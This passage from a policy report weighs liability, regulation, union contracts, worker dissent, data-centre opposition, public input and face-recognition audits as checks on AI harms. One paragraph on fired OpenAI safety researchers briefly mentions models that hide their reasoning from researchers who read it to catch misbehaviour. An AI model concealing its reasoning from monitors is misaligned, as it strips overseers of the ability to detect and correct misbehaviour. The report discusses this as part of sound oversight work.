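*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, a study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, documents the fall in implant patents that Gans cites as a drawback of liability. In the late 1980s, a jaw implant containing Teflon injured many patients. Its small manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but only after an expensive defence, and suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Patents on implants then fell by about 35% compared with patents on other medical devices.

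The study is well designed, and its mechanism could easily apply to AI. A company that sells access to a general model is a supplier to thousands of hospitals, schools and shops, and earns little from each. If it had to defend itself whenever one of them misused the model, it might refuse to serve the riskiest fields, including some where AI could do the most good. The developers of a free open-weight model would have even less reason to accept the risk.

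However, the study concerns liability that fell on a supplier with little control over the finished product. By contrast, Galasso and Luo found in earlier work on medical malpractice that patenting of medical devices fell where US states limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Liability seems to encourage safety inventions when it falls on someone who can use them.

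Compliance can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more customers. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT, provides good evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the GDPR came into force in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half.

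Some of those suppliers and apps were collecting data that people would have preferred to keep private, so losing them was not entirely bad. But this evidence matters to anyone who wants AI built outside the large companies, because rules with a fixed cost per company would burden a small team adapting Apertus much more than they would burden Google.

Safety rules can also be cheap compared with what they protect. Simons and colleagues estimate that the average new American car in 2019 had $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965, and that safety standards accounted for about two thirds of that cost. They note that equipment tends to get cheaper as manufacturers learn to make it more efficiently.

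### Whether existing law is enough

Huang told Goldman Sachs that the regulators who already oversee each industry can deal with AI, such as NHTSA for cars and the Federal Aviation Administration for planes. The cases above partly support him. Italy, using a general privacy law, and the authors, using copyright law, both got more out of AI companies than New York did with a law written specifically for AI.

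But copyright owners are unusually well placed to sue. American law lets the owners of registered works claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving how much money they lost, so a lawsuit over half a million books could threaten even a rich company. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software has no such advantage. She would first have to find out that the software existed, and then show that it had discriminated against her. The shopkeeper could probably prove that she was fined, but the sum would rarely justify hiring a lawyer.

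Huang's example of NHTSA also supports making new rules at least as well as it supports relying on existing ones, because the agency made cars safer by writing dozens of detailed new standards. Sector regulators also tend to see a product at the end of its development, when the choices that made it harmful may have come much earlier. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue for oversight of every major stage, from design and training to changes made after release, and think it would reduce both present and future harms. This is a legal argument rather than a measured result, but the weakness of an audit law that covers only employers is an example of what they mean.

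### Rules without results so far

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect that August. The rules for high-risk uses, including hiring software, were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

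The part of the Act most like car safety standards has produced no evidence about harm, and even on the original timetable it would have had only four months to do so. Developers now publish summaries of their training data, an early result of the Act, but these show only what companies disclose. The delay gives researchers time to measure discrimination by hiring software before the rules take effect, which nobody did properly in New York.

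The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the largest developers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that in October 2026 the agency confirmed the subpoenas, which are part of an inquiry that began in the summer. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

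The FTC is relying on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so this will directly test Huang's view that existing law is enough. The FTC has not yet published a finding against either company, and any improvement in their models since the summer could have many other causes.

American states have passed their own AI laws, and opponents have tried several times to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that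 the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A single national law would spare companies from following 50 different sets of rules, which would help small companies most. It would also make it much harder to learn which rules work. Researchers know that strict seat-belt laws save more lives than weaker ones because states passed different laws at different times, and some went years without one.

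## Studies of worker and public pressure

Workers and the public can sometimes change how a company uses AI without a new law. Workers can strike and write what they win into contracts that an arbitrator enforces. In some countries, the law also requires employers to consult workers before installing software that monitors them. The engineers who build AI can refuse to work on a project, which gives them leverage because they are hard to replace.

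People mostly use these methods against harms that come from producing AI systems or using them as intended, which better models do little to prevent. For example, a program that times a call-centre worker's breaks more accurately makes it harder for her to take a longer one.

### The Hollywood writers' agreement

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), feared that studios would use a chatbot to produce a rough script and then hire a writer to fix it for the lower fee paid for rewrites. The agreement that ended the strike allows this but removes most of the saving. The table summarises the agreement's seven clauses on generative AI, using the text in WGA (2023).

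| Clause | Main terms | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Defines generative AI as software that learns patterns from data and produces content | Leaves out older tools, such as those for visual effects |
| B | AI is not a writer, and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work | Doesn't stop a studio from generating text |
| C | A studio must tell a writer when material it supplies came from AI, and can't use that material to reduce the writer's pay, credit or further rights in an original work | Covers only AI material that nobody has published or exploited, though studios promise not to publish it as a way round the rule |
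| D | A writer needs the studio's consent to use AI and must follow its policies | The studio can refuse |
| E | A studio can't require a writer to use AI to write | It can require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism detector |
| F | Both sides keep their legal rights over training AI on scripts | Leaves open whether training is allowed |
| G | Studios meet the union at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI | Confidentiality agreements may apply |

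Clause C is the main protection. If a studio gives a writer an AI screenplay to rewrite, it must pay at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material. Suppose a rewrite costs $30,000 and a screenplay $80,000. The clause would eliminate the $50,000 in fees that the studio could otherwise save by starting from an AI draft, however good the draft is.

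The clause can't help a writer the studio never hires. None of the seven clauses requires a studio to use a writer, but the 2023 agreement separately set minimum numbers of writers for television writers' rooms.

It is hard to tell how well studios have complied. The union's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had met with every major studio and seen no evidence that any was using AI to produce scripts. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists lobbying, letters and court briefs among the guild's recent actions, but no formal complaint against a studio under the AI clauses. The studios may be obeying the rules, or there may be violations that nobody has noticed or that the two sides settled privately.

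AI is common in the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026) reports that about 300 Netflix programmes used generative AI in production this year, a figure that covers much more than scripts. But it also quotes Dara Resnik, a television writer who uses AI for her own projects, as saying that its use is "pervasive" and that people are scared to admit it. Under clause D, a writer who secretly uses AI on a studio script breaks the agreement, so the union may have to enforce it against its own members as well as the studios.

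### What the 2026 contracts added

The writers' new contract runs until May 2030. According to WGA (2026), it keeps all the 2023 protections and requires a studio to notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work for training a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (Italy Meets Hollywood, 2026) describes such payments as a key union demand, but the studios refused to promise them, so a writer could still earn nothing when a studio licenses her scripts as training data.

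The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won stronger terms on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular actor. A producer who wants to use one has to show that it would add "significant additional value" compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of one, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract doesn't define the phrase, so its meaning will depend on what producers accept and arbitrators decide.

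If the two sides can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages that exceed an actor's pay. If damages were limited to that pay, a producer who broke the rule and lost in arbitration would owe only what it would have paid anyway, and one who wasn't caught would owe nothing.

Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) says that the directors' union also won new contract terms, which confirm directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage and require employers to pay for training in AI.

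These contracts show that strong unions can get rules on AI and keep them through a second round of bargaining. They don't show how many jobs or how much income the rules saved. Comparing writers with similar workers outside the agreement might help, but Hollywood has also been producing less, and the strike disrupted work for months.

### Consultation over monitoring software

Other unions have bargained over algorithmic management, in which software schedules, monitors or assesses workers. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the United Nations' International Labour Organization, is the widest comparison. They conclude that workers have more influence when employers can't easily move the work elsewhere, when laws or institutions support collective bargaining, and when workers with secure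 jobs stand up for those without.

In one case, a Norwegian telecommunications company monitored its call centres by video. The union complained to the national data protection agency, which found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy. Management then returned to more cooperative talks, and a taskforce that included the unions restricted the use of AI speech analysis for identifying individuals' performance. General privacy law gave the unions enough leverage without a special AI law, as it had given Italy's regulator in the ChatGPT case.

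The case of HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, shows why individual consent may protect workers poorly. In 2024 the company installed face-recognition gates for about 18,000 subcontracted workers without consulting them. About 93% signed consent forms, but more than 4,000 then joined a union petition against the system. The union said managers had warned workers that refusing could endanger their contracts. A court rejected the company's request to stop the union from obstructing the installation, and a labour commission ruled that the company had disciplined the union branch unjustly, but neither ordered the company to remove the gates.

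Protests have also reversed decisions. In the Indian state of Haryana, the government told community health workers to install an app that let managers monitor and control their phones. About 15,000 workers protested, and officials stopped forcing them to install it. In December 2023, South Korea's KB Bank planned to drop two call-centre contractors, which would have put 240 people out of work. The union blamed chatbots, which it said had cut customer contacts by 30%. The bank kept both contractors after a protest outside the bank, pressure from politicians and a statement of support from its permanent staff's union.

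It is unclear how long that victory will last. If chatbots did take over 30% of the work, the bank still has a reason to cut staff, and could do so by not replacing those who leave. South African bank workers had less success in 2019, when a court blocked their national strike over branch closures. They later negotiated severance pay and new positions, but could not bargain directly over the technology.

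The cases collected by Doellgast and colleagues are good evidence of how pressure can work, but not of how often it does. The researchers looked for cases in which workers had engaged with employers or governments over AI, so workplaces where nobody objected are mostly missing. Some accounts also rely heavily on union officials, who may overstate their own role.

### Surveys of consulted and unconsulted workers

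Surveys can include workplaces where nothing dramatic happened. In early 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), by Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke, reports that workers who used AI were more likely to say it had improved their performance and working conditions if their employer consulted staff about new technology.

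Consultation may have caused some of this difference. Staff can tell managers that a scheduling program doesn't account for the school run before the managers buy it. But employers who consult staff may also pay better, train people more and choose less intrusive software in the first place. The survey also relied on workers' own assessments, took place before ChatGPT was released, and missed anyone who had already lost a job to AI.

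There is stronger evidence on workers' legal rights to a say in company decisions generally. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed studies of elected worker representatives on company boards and in workplaces, and found that the effects on workers and firms were mostly zero or small and positive. This is evidence against both the fear that consultation cripples companies and the expectation that it will transform working life. The effects could be different for AI, since workplace representatives discuss details such as monitoring software, but that would need testing.

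A large employer could test the effect of consulting staff with a fairly simple experiment. It could introduce the same scheduling software at 100 sites, consult staff beforehand at 50 chosen at random, and compare injuries, resignations and disputed shifts between the two groups a year later.

### Contractors whose work can move

Employers can respond to pressure by giving the work to someone else. In April 2023, 41 YouTube Music workers employed by the contractor Cognizant voted unanimously to join a union. Less than a year later, the whole team lost their jobs. Doellgast and colleagues report that Google and Cognizant said the contracts had expired as planned, while the workers said previous contracts had been routinely renewed.

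A second group, which worked on Google's help pages for Accenture, shrank from 120 people to fewer than 30 after it began organising. Some had to train their replacements overseas. In December 2024, after most of the original group had gone, the union still won a contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes or mouse movements.

The longest dispute of this kind is in Kenya. In 2019 Facebook's owner, Meta, hired the contractor Sama to remove violent and abusive posts in eastern and southern Africa. Sama's staff in Nairobi also labelled abusive text for OpenAI to help make ChatGPT less toxic, and *Time* reported in 2023 that they took home less than about $2 an hour. Some Facebook moderators said they had to watch horrific material for eight hours a day, for $414 a month and with little counselling, according to ABC News' *Facebook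 loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. All of them were involved in a lawsuit, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

Daniel Motaung, a moderator, sued Meta and Sama, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union-busting. His was the first of three Kenyan lawsuits against Meta that Nothias (2026) describes. In March 2023 Sama stopped moderating content, citing economic reasons, and allAfrica reports that this led to mass job losses in Nairobi. A larger group then sued. Legalbrief's *Lawsuit against Meta to proceed in Kenya* reports their claims that they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, had blacklisted them.

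The case moved slowly. Both sides agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the talks collapsed in October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low. In December a judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay the moderators while the case continued, according to DW's *Kenya* (2023). In September 2024 an appeal court ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya even though a contractor had employed them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* reports that the labour court postponed a further ruling in February 2026, which delayed progress towards a trial. In April the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026).

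The moderators have therefore established the important principle that a large foreign company may have to answer in a local court for how its contractors treat people. But by then they had been out of work for three years, and Meta's moderation work had moved again. In April 2025 *The Guardian* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that about 150 people were doing similar work for Majorel in Ghana, and that some had similar complaints about trauma and pay. Lawyers were preparing another case there.

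Pressure in one country can move a harm elsewhere instead of reducing it, at least while the work is easy to relocate. If courts in other countries follow the Kenyan appeal ruling, companies may eventually gain less by moving the work, because workers in the new location could sue them too.

### Dissent inside AI companies

An AI engineer has much more bargaining power than a content moderator, but even when engineers win, the project may continue at another company. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire, and Palantir and other firms took over the work.

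OpenAI's staff had even more influence in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and Altman was back within days. But they were supporting their chief executive, and many owned shares whose value depended on the company staying intact. Staff who want a company to drop a product or move more slowly are usually a minority with less leverage.

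OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, which shows how exposed such a minority can be. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni was trying to get companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, because researchers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Jasmine Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development.

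*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's investigation of a leak about the design of its models. Security staff examined three researchers' personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

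OpenAI said the researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, the messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

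The researchers deny leaking confidential information and say they never got a written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as replying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

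Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Either way, the case shows a weakness in staff influence. Safety staff need confidential information to know what to object to, and outside experts often need some of it to check the staff's claims, but the company decides what staff may share, investigates alleged breaches and chooses the punishment. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the dismissed researchers said they feared colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, the firings could weaken dissent even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

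The researchers got some of what they wanted. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot in which METR and another safety group worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The pacing petition had 1,386 signatures. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Wang guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading AI companies. Within months, several chief executives had endorsed the idea of pacing, though they had many other reasons to.

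Most of this dissent was about future risks. A dispute more relevant to current harms became public in February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

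### Opposition to data centres

Residents can have more power over a data centre than its workers do, because a developer often needs permission from a local council. From January to March 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025 were worth $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026.

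The phrase "blocked or delayed" combines two very different outcomes. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted them separately, with $18 billion of projects blocked over two years (28% of the total) and $46 billion delayed. If the same share applied to early 2026, opponents would have blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion.

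Power shortages and permit problems also delay data centers, in addition to local opposition. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 may be late, partly for these two reasons. Some of the projects that residents held up would probably have been late anyway.

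A project's value is also a poor measure of its harm. A $2 billion data centre that runs on gas turbines beside a school might do more damage than a $10 billion one that runs on clean power in a desert. Nobody has added up the pollution, water use or electricity costs that the 75 disrupted projects would have caused.

Individual cases suggest that opposition can improve a project, move it, or both. AI Now credits activists in Chile with a pause in construction. Residents there objected to the water use of a data centre Google planned in Santiago, and a court partly reversed its permit. Google then said in 2024 that it would redesign the data centre to use air cooling, which saves water but often needs more electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer pursued the project outside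 the city, with a design that used much less water.

In Memphis, civil rights and environmental groups campaigned against the gas turbines that powered xAI's data centre. In July 2025 the county gave the company a permit for 15 turbines, after campaigners had counted as many as 35 on the site. xAI then installed more turbines for its second data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, where residents began to complain about noise and pollution. Air quality may have improved for some people in Memphis but has probably worsened for people a few miles away.

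The effect of local opposition on total electricity use depends on what limits construction. If chips are scarce, a company that loses one site can put the same chips in another, and total electricity use hardly changes. If sites with enough power are scarce, a company that loses one has fewer working chips until it finds a replacement. Both are scarce now, so local opposition probably slows the build-out somewhat, but by less than the value of the affected projects suggests.

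Moving a data centre can still be worthwhile. If it moves from a site with 50,000 people nearby to one with 5,000, and pollution per person stays the same, the harm falls by 90%. But projects may move to places whose residents have less money, time or political influence, and these places are often already the most polluted. A good study would record where each rejected project went and who lived there.

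### Boycotts and threats to leave

Customers have occasionally pushed a company to change an AI policy quickly. In August 2023 people noticed that the terms of the video-call service Zoom seemed to let it train AI on their calls, and many threatened to leave. Within days the company changed the terms and said it would not use customers' audio, video or chats for training. Customers got a good result with little effort, but they could easily switch to a rival, and Zoom had little to lose by changing its terms.

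Boycotts of a popular product are less likely to succeed. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT in early 2026, at first over an OpenAI executive's political donation and later over the company's work for the Pentagon. OpenAI added limits on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract in March, after criticism from customers, employees and others. But ChatGPT had far more users in September than the previous autumn, so the campaign evidently did little to reduce its use.

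Research on older campaigns suggests that lost sales may not be the main source of pressure on companies. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that media attention made companies more likely to concede, especially if their sales or reputation had already declined. This helps explain why a boycott can win a concession without reducing sales. Boycotts will therefore work best against harms that make a good news story. Some people harmed by AI can't boycott it, such as applicants wrongly rejected by hiring software and families living beside data centres.

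### Public input into model rules

In the best test of public input, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Researchers then trained one model on rules drawn from the public's choices and another on rules that Anthropic had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

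The researchers trained both models in much the same way, so the rules are a likely cause of the difference. This is better evidence than most studies of public pressure provide. However, the study measured answers to a bias test, not what happened to people who used the chatbot, and the researchers had to combine and reword the public's statements before they could train on them. Anthropic later said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

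OpenAI tried a lighter version in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave, compared their answers with its written rules, and changed some of the rules where people disagreed with them. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to accept, so the public could only advise.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations, are more independent but often have less influence on products. Belgium convened 60 people to discuss AI in 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Their recommendations for European policy have had no measured effect on the harms considered here. Assemblies may be most useful for decisions with no correct technical answer, such as whether a city should accept a data centre in return for tax revenue.

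Polls include many more people, but respondents get no time to study the question. In a 2025 Gallup survey of Americans, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* (2026) reports that nearly half of Americans objected to data centres in a 2025 Ipsos poll. These results show public support for regulation and opposition to data centres, but they are not evidence that slower development or fewer data centres would reduce harm, since most respondents have no way of knowing.

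### Who benefits, and which campaigns researchers miss

The Hollywood agreements cover few people. The vote on the writers' 2026 contract was 4,282 to 456, according to WGA (2026). The actors' union has about 160,000 members, according to SAG-AFTRA (2024), but that includes broadcasters and others who work under different contracts. About one American employee in ten belongs to any union. Most people whose jobs AI could change have no contract of this kind and no strong union to negotiate one.

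Agreements can help people beyond the workers who negotiated them, though. Doellgast and colleagues report that Canadian screenwriters followed their American counterparts with similar rules on disclosure, pay and credit. Brazilian banks agreed to fund 3,000 scholarships for women to study information technology, with priority for those in vulnerable situations. Consultation rights set by law can help even more people, because they don't depend on each union winning a strike.

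A more serious concern is that agreements may protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those looking for one. If a contract makes it costly to dismiss experienced workers or cut their pay, an employer can save money by hiring fewer beginners, the group for whom the evidence of job losses from AI is strongest. Some teachers quoted by the Los Angeles Times think AI could help young screenwriters without connections develop and pitch their ideas, so strict limits on its use might favour insiders. Minimum staffing rules partly address this because they require studios to fill posts, not just pay well for them, but they don't reserve any posts for newcomers.

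The record also over-represents successful campaigns. Suppose that 200 groups of workers oppose a new monitoring system and 20 of them win. If researchers write about 18 of the winners and 12 of the losers, readers will see a success rate of 60%, although the true rate is 10%. Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects has a similar problem, because it leaves out projects that went ahead on time despite opposition. Dividing 75 by the 833 opposition groups wouldn't give a success rate, since several groups may oppose the same project and others may have only just begun.

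Researchers could correct this by choosing which campaigns to follow before anyone knows the result. The 833 groups would be a good sample to start with. After three years, researchers could count how many projects the groups had stopped, moved or improved, and compare pollution and electricity bills near those sites with those near similar, unopposed projects.

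## Three harms that drew both technical fixes and outside pressure

The effects of better technology and outside pressure are easier to tell apart in three cases than in most, because journalists and researchers recorded what happened and when. The cases are face recognition, chatbots that talk to people in distress, and sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people.

The order of events can rule out some explanations. If a company changed its product before a lawsuit was filed, the lawsuit can't have caused the change. As with laws, it also helps to compare a company or police force with a similar one that faced less pressure, though each comparison here involves only a few companies or forces.

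### An audit that named the companies

Face recognition programs aren't frontier models, but they have improved very quickly, so they are a good test of how far accuracy alone can reduce a harm. The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), looked at a related task. It tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In two standard sets of test photos, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well on those sets while failing badly on darker faces.

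The researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, in December 2017. They published the results, naming the companies, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two more companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
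|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of getting the results. Amazon's error rate in 2018 was close to what IBM's and Megvii's had been before the audit. This suggests that naming the companies helped lower their error rates, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so those two may also have improved from higher ones.

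Amazon updated its program after the 2019 paper named it. *Saving Face* (2020) later found that both Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task that researchers had publicly audited. On age estimation, the companies' error rates for the best-served group and for darker-skinned women still differed by about 29 percentage points. A general advance in the technology would probably have narrowed both gaps, so the companies seem to have fixed what the auditors measured.

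Microsoft improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. This didn't need a breakthrough, and Microsoft could have done it before the audit, but had apparently not looked for the problem or not thought it urgent.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. Police forces bought from other companies instead. Clearview AI, now one of the most widely used suppliers, says it has collected more than 70 billion face images from the internet.

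### What accuracy fixed

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has for years tested how well systems recognise a person, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex, using photos that the companies never see. In its tests, errors have roughly halved every two years. FAS reports that between 2020 and 2025 the error rate fell by a factor of three for comparing two good photos and by a factor of five for finding a mugshot in a large collection. The best mugshot system missed a correct match about once in 2,000 searches. Better technology has clearly removed most of the errors for travellers at passport gates and people unlocking their phones.

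Police face a harder problem, because a false match matters more to them than a missed one. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches by comparing photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. FAS reports that the most accurate system in March 2025 made a false match in about 1 in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. NIST has few photos of some of these groups, so the extreme ratios are unreliable. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that in practice the difference between racial groups is only about 1.5 to 1.

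Searches of a whole database show similar gaps. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, includes one example in which a system wrongly matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men. The system's owner could reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but would then miss more real matches.

Greater accuracy doesn't reliably spread errors more evenly across groups. In 2019 NIST found that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate. But when FAS looked at later versions from several companies, it found that some had greatly reduced the ratio of error rates between groups, while others had let it grow even as their total errors fell. If error rates drop from 2% and 4% to 1% and 2%, both groups are better off, but the second is still twice as likely to be affected by an error.

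Much of the gain also disappears on surveillance footage. In an FAS comparison, a leading system missed about 1 in 500 matches on mugshots and 1 in 30 on kiosk photos, which are far better than most images from a shop camera.

Some false matches occur no matter how accurate the software is. Police often set it to return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. As Grother points out, if the culprit isn't in the database, such a search always returns innocent people. A more accurate program may return innocent people who look more like the culprit.

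An officer is supposed to catch these mistakes, but comparing strangers' faces is hard. In a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues, people who checked lists of eight candidates made errors about half the time. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students, though trained specialists did considerably better.

### Arrests and police rules

Known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition have increased while the technology has improved. FAS counted at least nine in the United States by March 2026. There were more than a dozen by June, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, and at least 16 by September, according to an expert quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate, because some of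 the arrests happened years before anyone reported them, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

The case of Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother, is the most useful for comparing police forces. According to her lawsuit, a Clearview search matched her to a woman who had robbed banks with fake identity cards in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo's police declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match, but Fargo's police got a warrant. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025, although her records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She spent more than five months in jail and lost her home and her car.

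Both forces had the same match from the same software, so the software's accuracy can't explain why one arrested the Tennessee woman and the other didn't. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* says that West Fargo's policy barred officers from relying on a match alone. But one pair of decisions can't prove that the policy made the difference, and the account comes from the plaintiff.

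A written policy isn't enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Police rules in Florence, Kentucky, allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads, but a detective allegedly relied on one to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the legal immunity that often protects police officers. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes similar arrests in Florida, where police treated possible matches as sufficient grounds.

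New York's police have a specialist unit that checks photo quality and reviews facial recognition matches. They still arrested Trevis Williams after the software suggested him and the victim picked him from a set of photos. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. A witness may be poor corroboration for a match, because software that finds lookalikes will tend to find people whom a witness confuses with the culprit.

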